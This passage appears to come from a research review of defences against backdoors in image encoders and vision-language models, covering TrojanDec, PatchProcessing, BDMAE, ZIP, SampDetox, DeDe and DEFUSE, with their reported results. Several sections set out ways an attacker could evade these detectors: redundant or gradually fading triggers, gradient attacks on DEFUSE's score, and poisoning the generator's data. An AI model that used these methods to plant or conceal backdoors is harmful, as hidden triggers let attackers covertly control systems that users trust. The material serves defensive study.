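The mask can also be too large. If nearly every mask covers much of the trigger, all the similarities are low and form a single group. On the small images, performance got worse when the mask was wider than about 17 pixels, slightly above the default of 15.

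Mask size could be a serious problem for TrojanDec on large images. For CLIP, which takes 224×224-pixel images, Liu and colleagues used a mask 150 pixels wide. Wherever such a mask goes, it covers a central square of roughly 80×80 pixels. BadCLIP's trigger is a 32×32-pixel patch in the centre, so every mask would hide it and TrojanDec should miss it. A smaller mask would avoid this, but the defender has to choose the size without knowing the trigger. The test with random trigger positions used only small encoders, so it would not have revealed the problem.

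The evidence for the repair step is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues report low ASRs after repair but not PA. They report that filling in the masked area raised accuracy from 66% to 73% on STL-10 and from 38% to 60% on house numbers. However, the higher figures are the same as their figures for clean images, and TrojanDec flags only about 1% of clean images. Repairing so few images can't raise accuracy by 7 or 22 points, so it is unclear what this comparison measured. On the large encoders, the diffusion model also has to generate about 45% of the image.

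### PatchProcessing: counting label changes

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, look at how often a classifier changes its mind about an altered image. They use two alterations, PatchDrop, which removes random patches, and PatchShuffle, which rearranges them. For each one, the defender makes $T$ altered copies of an image $x$ and counts the changes of label:

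$$F(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x)\neq h(R_t(x))\big]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $R_t(x)$ is the $t$-th altered copy. Vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, usually still recognise an object when some patches are missing, but dropping even a few patches often breaks a small trigger. An unusually high count under PatchDrop is therefore suspicious. Shuffling the patches makes objects hard to recognise, but a trigger pattern spread over the whole image remains largely effective, so an unusually low count under PatchShuffle is suspicious.

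The defender sets the thresholds with up to 1,000 clean images, normally at the 90th percentile for PatchDrop and the 10th for PatchShuffle. On a vision transformer trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, the method caught 90% of images with a patch trigger and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, it caught 96% but wrongly flagged 35%. It was less reliable on convolutional networks such as ResNets. When the trigger was a faint reflection over the whole image, the method caught 91% of triggered Tiny-ImageNet images on the vision transformer but 12% on a ResNet-18.

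PatchProcessing needs labels, so it can run only after the user has built a classifier. In Huang and colleagues' tests on encoders, it caught 41% to 84% of triggered images and flagged 23% to 32% of clean ones. Against BadCLIP, it caught 83% of triggered images with the vision transformer and 63% with the ResNet, the same pattern that Doan and colleagues found. A trigger can also move a representation a long way without changing the label, and a harmless alteration can change the label of an image near the boundary between two classes. BackdoorIDS and TrojanDec avoid both problems by measuring the representation directly.

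### BDMAE: finding the trigger by restoring the image

*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduces BDMAE, a defence designed for classifiers that uses a masked autoencoder to find a trigger and replace it. The autoencoder divides the image into a 14×14 grid of patches and can restore a plausible picture when three quarters of them are missing. It usually has not seen the trigger before, so it is unlikely to restore it.

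BDMAE restores the image 25 times with different random masks. It scores each patch on how different the restored patch looks from the original and on how often masking the patch changes the classifier's label. It then refines the scores with further masks, favouring patches next to other suspicious ones because triggers are usually continuous. Finally, it replaces the most suspicious patches, up to a quarter of the image, with restored ones.

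The method worked well on small images. On CIFAR-10, the larger version had a clean accuracy of 92.7% (93.3% without the defence) and a poisoned accuracy of 91.1%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, while poisoned accuracy was 73.9%. The purifier thus did more harm to clean images than to triggered ones, probably because a clean image has no trigger to find, so the patches whose removal changes the label are those showing the object.

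Sun and colleagues considered only triggers that cover a small area. Irregularly shaped triggers that varied between images were harder to remove, and 21% to 27% of triggered traffic signs still received the target label.

A user who has only an encoder could keep the first score, which compares images, but not the second, which needs labels. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts BDMAE to vision language models this way. The original BDMAE results suggest that dropping the second score weakens the defence considerably. With the first score alone, the larger version left ASR between 21% and 44% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, compared with an average of 4% for the full method. A natural replacement for the second score would compare representations instead of labels, as TrojanDec does.

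### ZIP and SampDetox: restoring the image without asking the model

ZIP and SampDetox never query the suspect model, so they work on encoders without any changes. Their inventors nevertheless designed them for image classifiers.

ZIP, by Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, first blurs the image or removes its colour, then lets a diffusion model restore the detail. Let $A$ be the blur and $A^\dagger$ the operation that enlarges the blurred image to its original size. Any image $x$ is then the sum of two parts:

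$$x = A^\dagger A x + (I-A^\dagger A)x$$

ZIP keeps the coarse content of the incoming image, which survives blurring. It then uses a diffusion model to generate the fine detail that blurring removes, matching it to the coarse content.

If the image contains a trigger $p$, its coarse part also contains $A^\dagger A p$, the blurred trigger. An ideal purifier would subtract this, but the defender doesn't know $p$. Shi and colleagues argue that the blurred trigger is usually negligible because attackers prefer faint triggers. In the later steps of the restoration, they use a better approximation. Their argument doesn't hold for every patch. If blurring averages the pixels in blocks of 2×2, a chequerboard of single black and white pixels becomes plain grey, but a large white square stays white.

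*SampDetox* treats faint and conspicuous triggers differently. Yang, Jia and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and measured how visible each trigger was and how much noise it took to disable it. A little noise disabled faint triggers, and every trigger that withstood a lot of noise was conspicuous. SampDetox therefore adds light noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model, which should destroy faint triggers. It then compares the result with the original. Areas that look different probably contain a conspicuous trigger, so it adds heavy noise there and restores them.

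Another group's results on CIFAR-10 classifiers, in *Lite-BD* (2026), support the method for most faint triggers but not for conspicuous ones.

| Trigger | ASR with ZIP | PA with ZIP | ASR with SampDetox | PA with SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 2.2% | 98.8% | 3.4% |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 6.4% | 72.4% | 6.3% | 64.8% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 5.4% | 82.7% | 5.4% | 73.7% |
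| Stripes (SIG) | 92.0% | 7.9% | 30.7% | 30.9% |

SampDetox's second stage is designed to remove visible patches, so the method's failure on the first row conflicts with its inventors' claim that it can destroy all kinds of triggers. ZIP's failure fits the formula above, and other papers report it too. *BadToken* (2025) found that ZIP only partly protected a vision-language model, because patch triggers could reappear after the restoration. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failure to its use of the same treatment for every trigger.

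Huang and colleagues tested both purifiers on the same five encoders as BackdoorIDS. Each cell below gives ASR, then CA.

| Attack | No defence | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.5%, 79.1% | 15.9%, 62.2% | 11.4%, 63.5% |
| DRUPE | 83.1%, 75.0% | 21.2%, 62.0% | 14.4%, 60.9% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 57.5% | 48.3%, 45.2% | 32.2%, 49.0% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 100.0%, 61.4% | 54.7%, 47.5% | 46.6%, 49.3% |
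| BadVision (with caption score) | 99.0%, 85.3 | 82.0%, 72.3 | 44.0%, 67.6 |

Both purifiers did much worse against triggers that the attacker had optimised. With BadCLIP on the vision transformer, ZIP left ASR at 54.68%. BadVision's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. According to the study behind SampDetox, light noise should destroy such a trigger, yet 44% of the attacks succeeded. That study covered ten existing attacks on classifiers, and the link it found between visibility and robustness may not hold when an attacker optimises a trigger to be both faint and robust.

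The results for simple patches are hard to reconcile. ZIP removed most of the effect of BadEncoder's white square but none of the effect of a patch in the Lite-BD tests. The two groups used different triggers and models, and neither explains the difference. The BadEncoder test also used images of house numbers, for which ASR can be high even without a backdoor.

Both purifiers lowered CA by 8 to 17 points on the classification tasks, although they might be expected to preserve accuracy better than a detector with many false alarms. The diffusion model redraws every image, including clean ones, and *SemPurify* (2026) points out that ZIP's restoration can alter fine visual details. Huang and colleagues didn't report PA, so their results don't show how often the purifiers recovered the right answer.

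### Triggers that fade gradually

BackdoorIDS relies on a sudden jump in the representation, which some triggers may not produce. Suppose that each new mask turned the representation by the same small angle, so that it moved evenly from banana to dog. With a scaling factor of 5, the radius calculated from the first five representations would be about five of these steps. DBSCAN would link the whole series into one cluster, and the detector would classify the image as clean.

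Faint patterns that cover the whole image are most likely to behave like this. Each visible part of the pattern may add a little to its effect, and random masks hide the pattern and the object at about the same rate. CTRL's frequency pattern is a good candidate because the attack's success depends strongly on the pattern's intensity. The triggers of BLTO, GhostEncoder and INACTIVE also spread small changes over the image.

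Huang and colleagues tested none of these four attacks. They did catch 97% of the images triggered with BadVision's whole-image pattern, so a trigger that covers the whole image can still be detected. But BadVision's attacker optimised the pattern to control the output strongly, which makes a sudden change more likely.

Liu and colleagues used a faint overlay to plant a backdoor in an encoder, but they judged the attack unsuccessful and did not run TrojanDec against it. Their figures show that the attack worked on one of the three tasks, satellite images, where ASR was 100% and accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 72.0%. TrojanDec's performance against a successful attack of this kind is therefore unknown.

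The most direct evidence comes from Doan and colleagues' experiments on classifiers. They found that dropping patches had little effect on whole-image triggers, which survived about as well as the objects in the images. We would expect this if the effects of the trigger and the object weaken together. However, they measured the attack's average success across images, which can fall gradually even if the output for each image changes suddenly.

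An attacker can also use a trigger that still works when much of the image is masked. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor in vision transformers that stays active as long as enough parts of the trigger remain visible, and argues that adding redundant parts makes PatchDrop less effective. Redundancy could also work against BackdoorIDS and TrojanDec. If an image contained 20 copies of a trigger, each the size of one patch, and any one could activate the backdoor, masking three quarters of the patches would hide all 20 only about 0.3% of the time, so BackdoorIDS would rarely detect a jump in the representation. Against TrojanDec, two copies in opposite corners might be enough, because no single mask would cover both.

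An attacker who controls the encoder's training could also teach it to respond gradually, by including partly masked triggered images whose intended representations move step by step from the target's to the true one. Huang and colleagues did not test BackdoorIDS against an attacker who knew how it worked.

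## Rebuilding the image from its representation

A defender can also turn a representation back into a picture. If a photograph of a dog comes back as a banana, the trigger is exposed. Unlike masking, this check doesn't depend on breaking the trigger, so it should also work on triggers that survive heavy masking or fade gradually. It needs only one query to the suspect encoder per image.

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this idea against adversarial images, which contain small changes computed for each picture to make a model misread it. The defence gives the suspect vision-language model's caption for an incoming image to an image generator, then compares the generated picture with the original. An encoder returns a vector instead of a caption, so the defender first has to train a network that turns such vectors into pictures.

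Even without a trigger, the rebuilt image can differ from the original in almost every pixel, because the vector leaves out so much detail. DeDe therefore gives the network a few pieces of the original image. DEFUSE instead compares what the two images show.

### DeDe: filling in a masked image

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, train a decoder for each suspect encoder:

1. Collect unlabelled images and get the suspect encoder's representation of each.
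2. Mask 90% of each image at random, and encode the visible patches with a small network $h_e$.
3. Train a decoder $h_d$ to rebuild the whole image from the representation and the visible patches.
4. Mask 99% of an incoming image, rebuild it, and flag it if the pixel error is more than 1.5 times the average training error.

The pixel error is

$$\ell(x) = \big\|x - h_d\big(\tilde f(x),\, h_e(M \odot x)\big)\big\|^2$$

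where $M \odot x$ is the image with the masked patches hidden. The visible patches supply colours and textures that the representation lacks. Hiding more of the image at test time makes the decoder depend more on the representation. A 32×32 image has 64 patches of 4×4 pixels, so the decoder gets about six of them in training and at most one at test time. For a triggered dog, it might draw a banana in the dog's colours or something meaningless, and either would differ greatly from the photograph.

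Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on ResNet-18 encoders and on CLIP with a vision transformer. They trained one set of decoders on the dataset used to plant the backdoor (CIFAR-10 or ImageNet) and another on STL-10. Half of the 10,000 test images carried a trigger. They compared DeDe with ASSET, which needs clean images from the training data.

| Attack | TPR, FPR (same dataset) | AUROC (same dataset) | AUROC (STL-10) | AUROC of ASSET |
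|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1%, 6.9% | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CTRL | 87.2%, 12.8% | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.799 |
| DRUPE | 97.6%, 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.858 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100%, 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0%, 14.9% | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.773 |

DRUPE hides the representations of triggered images among ordinary ones, but this didn't help it against DeDe, which checks each representation against its image. The choice of decoder data mattered mainly for BadCLIP. When only 1% of the test images carried a trigger, the AUROC of the first set of decoders was still about 0.90 or higher for every attack.

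The true and false positive rates are less informative. They add up to about 100% in every row, which suggests that Hou and colleagues chose the threshold at which the rates of missed triggers and false alarms are equal. A defender can't find that threshold without triggered images, so these figures probably don't show how well the threshold of 1.5 times the training error works.

Hou and colleagues also had to adjust the defence for CTRL. Its triggered images had representations far from those of any ordinary image, and the decoder had never learned to reconstruct images from such representations. To fill this gap, they added the representations of random noise images to the training data. They also masked only 75% of each image in training. They made these changes only for CTRL, although a defender wouldn't know which attack to expect.

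Hou and colleagues also built CIFAR-10 classifiers on the encoders and put triggers in 1% of the classifiers' training images. Filtering both the training and the test images with DeDe reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 95% to below 5% for four of the attacks, and from 98% to 31% for BadCLIP. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The BadCLIP result provides little evidence about backdoors in encoders. When the classifier's training images were clean, BadCLIP's ASR was only 12% without any defence, so most of the attack's success depended on poisoned images in the user's own data.

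Training a decoder on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes on one GPU. Huang and colleagues could then check an image in 0.02 to 1 second, depending on the encoder. However, they and other groups have found DeDe much less accurate on larger images.

### Problems with visible patches and pixel error

*DEFUSE* (Chen et al.) argues that the visible patches can prevent DeDe from detecting triggered images. If the patches are enough to rebuild most of the image, the decoder can learn to rely on them and make little use of the representation. It then reconstructs a triggered image of a dog as a dog, and the pixel error stays low.

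They tested this by varying the trigger size on 32×32 images of traffic signs. A large trigger covers more of the sign and leaves the decoder fewer useful patches, so it has to rely on the representation. With a trigger 4 pixels wide, the rebuilt pictures closely resembled the originals and AUROC fell to 0.82, while ASR was still 96%. An attacker can therefore weaken DeDe by using a smaller trigger.

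Pixel error also depends on how busy the picture is. Chen and colleagues rebuilt 150,000 images from Conceptual Captions and found that simple statistics, such as variation in local texture, explained half of the variation in pixel error. Pictures with text, logos or clutter had the largest errors, so a detector based on pixel error would tend to raise false alarms on them. The same statistics explained only 7% of the variation in cosine similarity under DINOv2.

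They also argue mathematically that pixel distances become less useful as images get larger. If an image's $d$ values are independent random noise with variance 1, its length as a vector is close to $\sqrt{d}$. For a 32×32 colour image this is about 55, and the length typically varies by 1.3% between images. For a 224×224 image it is about 388 and varies by only 0.2%, so all such images are almost equally far from zero and from one another. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related, so the argument applies only loosely to photographs, and the texture results are better evidence.

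### DEFUSE: from likelihood to meaning

DEFUSE gives the generator only the representation $z$. Following Bayes' rule, it treats an image $x$ as suspicious if a clean image with that representation would be unlikely to look like $x$. Suppose $z$ is the representation of a banana. An attacker can put the trigger on any picture, so $P(x\mid \text{triggered},z)$ is similar for most pictures. But clean images with this representation almost always show bananas, so if $x$ shows a dog, $P(x\mid \text{clean},z)$ is tiny and a trigger is the more likely explanation. A generator trained on clean images can estimate $P(x\mid \text{clean},z)$.

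Estimating the probability of the exact pixels doesn't work, however. Chen and colleagues found it extremely difficult to rebuild images faithfully with RAE, a recent method for generating images from representations, so they check only whether the generated picture shows the same thing as the original. Bayes' rule motivates this check but doesn't guarantee that it works, because the similarity of two pictures isn't a probability.

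The generator is Stable Diffusion XL, a public diffusion model that normally makes pictures from text prompts. DEFUSE replaces the prompt with the suspect encoder's representation. A learned matrix $W$ turns $z$ into four vectors of the kind that the generator normally receives for words. During fine-tuning, the defender adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image and trains the generator to predict that noise from the noisy image $x(t)$, the noise step $t$ and the representation:

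$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x(t),\, t,\, zW)\|^2\big]$$

Most of the generator stays frozen, so it can still generate realistic photographs. Fine-tuning changes only $W$ and the cross-attention layers, which combine the prompt with the picture. Within those layers, the weights that produce the queries from the picture also stay frozen. This worked better than training all of the cross-attention weights or only those that process the prompt.

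To check an incoming image, the defender generates a picture from its representation and compares the two pictures using a reference encoder $\phi$:

$$\text{score}(x) = s\big(\phi(x),\; \phi(G(\tilde f(x)))\big)$$

Here $G$ is the fine-tuned generator and $s$ is cosine similarity. The reference encoder is DINOv2 by default, and DEFUSE flags images that score below 0.1. Given a clean photograph of a dog, $G$ might generate another dog, resulting in a score of 0.6. If the same photograph has a banana trigger, $G$ might generate a banana, resulting in a score of 0.05.

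The best threshold varies between datasets. Chen and colleagues found that a straight line based on DINOv2 similarity explained about two thirds of this variation, so a defender could use it to estimate a threshold for new data. However, fitting the line required triggered images, and it might not hold for a very different attack.

### How well DEFUSE detects triggers

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 900 classes of ImageNet. They tested it on seven attacks against CLIP encoders and ResNet-18s, using 224×224-pixel images. They report recall (the same as TPR) and precision. The false positive rates below follow from these two figures if half the test images carried a trigger, as the results of the weakest detectors suggest.

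| Attack | Recall | Precision | Implied FPR | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 85.2% | 81.0% | 20% | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% | 23% | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 81.4% | 20% | 0.88 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 98.0% | 92.3% | 8% | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% | 17% | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 84.7% | 14% | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 83.2% | 19% | 0.90 |

An AUPRC of 0.81 to 0.96 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and no other detector in the comparison did better on any of the attacks. But wrongly flagging 8% to 23% of clean images would be a serious problem for a system that rarely receives images containing a trigger. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more triggered images through.

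Some of the missed triggers may have been harmless. SSL-Backdoor's ASR was only 51% in these tests, and CTRL's was 64%, so some triggered images probably kept a nearly normal representation. This can't explain the misses for DRUPE, whose ASR was almost 100%.

Although the generator was fine-tuned on everyday photographs, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 on chest X-rays, 0.98 on pictures of skin lesions, and 0.95 and 0.96 on two sets of aerial photographs.

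The main tests used bananas and lorikeets as targets, which look very different from most other things in ImageNet. A trigger that made an encoder represent dogs as wolves would be harder to detect, because the generated wolf would resemble the original dog. DINOv2 similarity also tends to be lower for crowded scenes and pictures without a clear main object, even when no trigger is present. Chen and colleagues found that a backdoor still lowered similarity substantially on such images, but a similar-looking target would probably lower it less.

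### Attacks on the score

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the whole defence and can compute gradients through the encoder, the generator and DINOv2. Starting from a triggered image $x$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the generated picture match:

$$\max_\delta\; s\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, \phi(G(\tilde f(x+\delta)))\big)\quad\text{with no pixel changed by more than } 16/255$$

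After 20 steps of optimisation, AUROC was 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before checking them raised it to 0.90. The researchers illustrate the attack with the scores of 50 randomly chosen images.

This is limited evidence that DEFUSE can withstand such an attacker. The attack didn't account for the added noise, but an attacker who expected it could optimise $\delta$ to work on average over many random samples of noise. On the other hand, the attack optimises only for a high score and doesn't require the backdoor to keep working. It can raise the score by disabling the trigger, so that the encoder represents the dog as a dog again. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the altered images still reached the target, so some of the apparent evasions may have been failed attacks.

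Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck against an attacker who averages over the defence's randomness. MirrorCheck picks its image generator and several reference encoders at random, and adds slight noise to the encoders' weights each time. With three encoders, detection accuracy under attack was about 95% at the two lower levels of weight noise, and with seven or more it was above 98% at every level. With a single encoder and the most weight noise, it was only 71%. The test covered only ten pairs of images and targets, and the attacker had to approximate gradients through the captioning step, so a stronger attack might do better. Still, choosing among several reference encoders would be a sensible addition to DEFUSE, which normally uses a single encoder that the attacker knows.

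An attacker might also poison the images used to fine-tune the generator, hoping it will learn to reconstruct the original picture from a triggered image's representation. Chen and colleagues added up to 30,000 triggered images to this data, about 3.3% of the total, and detection hardly changed. They suggest that pretraining already limits how the generator can turn representations into pictures.

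Another reason may be that the representations of triggered images contain too little information about the original pictures. If a thousand triggered pictures of different things all have nearly the same representation, even a generator trained on the poisoned images would usually produce the wrong picture. An attacker might avoid this by keeping some information about the original picture in each triggered representation, but Chen and colleagues did not test such an attack.

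### Repairing triggered images

DEFUSE can also act as a purifier. In this role it starts from a partly noisy version of the incoming image, 30% of the way through the noising process, rather than from pure noise. It removes the noise and sends the result to the encoder in place of the original. Chen and colleagues tested this on two CLIP encoders.

| Attack | ASR before and after | PA before and after | CA without purification |
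|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 95.2%, 8.0% | 0.0%, 22.0% | 62.9% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 28.4% | 60.1% |

The purifier almost always prevented the attacker's chosen result, but it recovered the right answer for only 22.0% and 28.4% of triggered images. About 70% were assigned to a class that was neither correct nor the attacker's target. A likely reason is that the generator still works from the corrupted representation, which makes the new picture more like a banana, while what remains of the photograph makes it more like a dog. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy on clean images after purification, so any loss of accuracy for ordinary users is unknown.

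DeDe's decoder is even less useful for repair. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues adjusted the representations from a BadEncoder-backdoored encoder to reduce the decoder's pixel error. This recovered the true class of at most 0.2% of triggered images. Adjustments strong enough to stop the attack completely reduced accuracy on clean images from 88% to below 2%. Reducing the pixel error doesn't necessarily produce the right representation, even though a large error can show that a representation is wrong.

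### What DEFUSE requires

The 900 ImageNet classes used for fine-tuning contain roughly a million images, and the defender needs the suspect encoder's representation of each. A customer of a commercial interface would therefore pay for about a million queries before checking any images. After that, each image needs only one query, compared with almost 200 for BackdoorIDS, so DEFUSE would use fewer queries overall after about 5,000 images. But each new encoder needs its own fine-tuned generator, so the defender may have to start again if the provider updates its encoder.

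The main experiments used poison-free images for fine-tuning, but the test with 30,000 triggered images suggests that a mostly clean set would be enough. Such a set is much easier to obtain than one guaranteed to be entirely clean.

Generating the pictures also takes time. Chen and colleagues used 30 sampling steps by default and found that 20 were enough, but they don't report how long an image takes. As a rough guide, Fares and colleagues needed about 5 seconds for 50 steps with older, smaller generators. At that rate, 20 steps would take about 2 seconds, which may be acceptable for checking uploaded photographs but not for a vehicle or robot that has to react immediately.

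DEFUSE also fails if the reference encoder shares the backdoor, because DINOv2 would then also represent the triggered photograph as a banana, which would match the generated banana.

### How much the reference encoder contributes

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring DEFUSE's generated pictures. The next table gives the AUROC of each.

| Measure of similarity | Carlini and Terzis | CTRL | BadEncoder |
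|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.735 | 0.605 | 0.689 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 0.660 | 0.682 | 0.628 |
| CLIP | 0.694 | 0.842 | 0.682 |
| Captions from a vision-language model | 0.958 | 0.831 | 0.890 |
| Vision transformer trained with labels | 0.981 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| DINOv2 | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.931 |

On Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, replacing pixel distance with DINOv2 raised AUROC from 0.735 to 0.997. Much of DEFUSE's success therefore depends on a good reference encoder. A poor choice can lose most of the generator's benefit, since CLIP did no better than pixel distance on two of the three attacks. Combining DINOv2 with CLIP or the labelled vision transformer performed worse than DINOv2 alone.

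Detection also depends on the generator. Chen and colleagues tried a version that needs no fine-tuning because it converts CLIP's image representations into text representations that the generator can already use. Without fine-tuning, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.86 with DINOv2 as the reference encoder, and from 0.93 to 0.76 with the labelled vision transformer. Within each family of generators, detection also improved as the generated pictures became more similar to the originals, as measured by DINOv2.

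These comparisons don't show that a defender needs to generate an image. The two encoders use different coordinates, so the generator turns the suspect vector into an image that DINOv2 can process. A small network that predicts one encoder's vectors from the other's could also make them comparable. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues compare vectors without generating images and report an average AUROC of 0.94 on seven attacks against image-only encoders. The encoders and attacks differ from those in the DEFUSE tests, so the figures don't show which method is better, but they suggest that the generator may use more computation than the comparison needs.

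## Checking an encoder against independent encoders

*The Platonic Defense* bases both a detector and a purifier on directly comparing the suspect encoder's vector with those of trusted encoders. Both depend on independently trained encoders agreeing about ordinary images, and researchers dispute how much they agree.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, so good models of either should end up with a similar structure.

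"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from than one with a single task. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

For a simplified world, they work out what contrastive encoders would converge to. With enough data, the representations of two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ satisfy

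$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dog and a lead each appear 10% of the time. By chance they would appear together 1% of the time, but they actually do so 2% of the time. The logarithm is then $\log 2 = 0.69$. Apart from $c$, the right-hand side depends only on the world, so every such encoder would arrange its vectors in the same way, up to a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event. Real photographs and captions don't meet this condition, because one caption can fit many photographs.

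### Measuring agreement

Different encoders use different coordinates, so researchers compare which images each encoder places close together. Huh and colleagues' main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For image $i$ in a collection of $n$ images, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{|N^a_k(i)\cap N^b_k(i)|}{k}$$

where $N^a_k(i)$ and $N^b_k(i)$ are the $k$ images nearest to $i$ according to encoders $a$ and $b$. If one encoder's three nearest neighbours of a dog photograph are images 4, 7 and 9, and the other's are 4, 9 and 12, the score is 2/3. The final score is the average over all images. Two unrelated encoders would score about $k/n$.

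Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models this way, using photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard benchmark agreed more with one another than weak models did. They also compared image encoders with language models given the images' captions. Better language models agreed more with the image encoders, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

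### How fine the agreement is

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the image-text result shows only coarse agreement. The original test used 1,024 image-caption pairs and $k=10$. In such a small collection, a photograph of a car may have few close matches, so its nearest neighbours in both models are only roughly related to it. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the image encoder, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

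The test used DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. At $k=10$, their agreement fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement stayed stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of pairs. The two models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

The defence normally compares image encoders with one another, and these agree much more than image and text encoders do. As the collection grew to a million images, two sizes of DINOv2 gave the same nearest neighbour 35% to 45% of the time, and DINOv2 and CLIP agreed less often. Agreement between image encoders fell by half at most over this range, whereas image-text agreement fell about fiftyfold. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues also compared how encoders rank the distances between pairs of images. The rank correlation was about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3 and about 0.95 between encoders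 of the same family.

Coarse agreement between encoders is enough to detect that one of them has represented a dog as a banana, but detecting that it has represented a dog as a wolf requires finer agreement, which image encoders have only in part.

Other critics question what the measurements mean. Koepke and colleagues report that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some similarity measures depend on network size. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence of global convergence but left the agreement between nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*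 (2026) accepts that representations share structure but denies that they are converging on an underlying reality.

The defence requires encoders to agree on ordinary images and disagree on triggered ones, but it doesn't require the philosophical claim to be true. A defender can test the first condition on clean images.

### Scoring how well representations fit together

Let $z$ be the suspect encoder's representation of an image, and let $r_1,\dots,r_K$ be the representations that $K$ trusted reference encoders give the same image. Chen and colleagues train a network to compute an energy $E$, a number that should be low if the representations fit together and high if they don't. By default they use two references, DINOv2 and the image encoder from Google's image-text model SigLIP2.

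Small networks first convert each representation to a vector of the same length. A transformer then processes these vectors together, so that each can influence the others. If $h_0$ is the transformer's output for the suspect encoder and $h_k$ is its output for reference $k$, the energy is given by

$$-E = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(h_0,h_k) + \beta$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\alpha>0$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers.

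The network learns from matched and mismatched examples. In a matched example, all the representations come from one image. To make a mismatched example, the defender replaces the suspect encoder's representation, some of the references' representations or all of them with those of other images. Training uses $M=4$ mismatched examples for each matched one and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{sig}(-E) - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1-\mathrm{sig}(-E_m)\big)$$

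where $\mathrm{sig}(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $E_m$ is the energy of the $m$-th mismatched example. This is a classification task with the answers "matched" and "mismatched". It requires neither labels nor triggered images.

Suppose training gives $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=-5$. For a clean photograph of a dog, the cosine similarities with the two references might be 0.9 and 0.8. Their average is 0.85, so the energy $E$ is −3.5 and the network assigns a 97% probability to a match. If a trigger makes the suspect encoder represent the dog as a banana, the similarities might fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The energy is then 3.5 and the probability of a match is 3%, so an energy threshold of 0 separates the two images.

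### Repairing the representation

The energy tells the defender that a representation is wrong but doesn't supply the right one. For this, Chen and colleagues train a second network, a denoiser $D$, with nearly the same structure. They add random noise $\epsilon$, multiplied by a noise level $\sigma$, to the suspect encoder's representations of clean images. The denoiser then learns to recover the originals with the help of the references:

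$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\|D(z+\sigma\epsilon,\; r_1,\dots,r_K,\;\sigma) - z\big\|^2\Big]$$

The factor $\lambda(\sigma)$ balances the noise levels. An ideal denoiser returns the average of the clean representations that could have produced the noisy vector, weighted by how probable each is given the references.

If $\tilde z$ is the noisy vector, a result called Tweedie's identity gives the direction in which representations become more probable:

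$$\nabla_{\tilde z}\log p_\sigma(\tilde z\mid r_1,\dots,r_K) = \frac{D(\tilde z, r_1,\dots,r_K,\sigma)-\tilde z}{\sigma^2}$$

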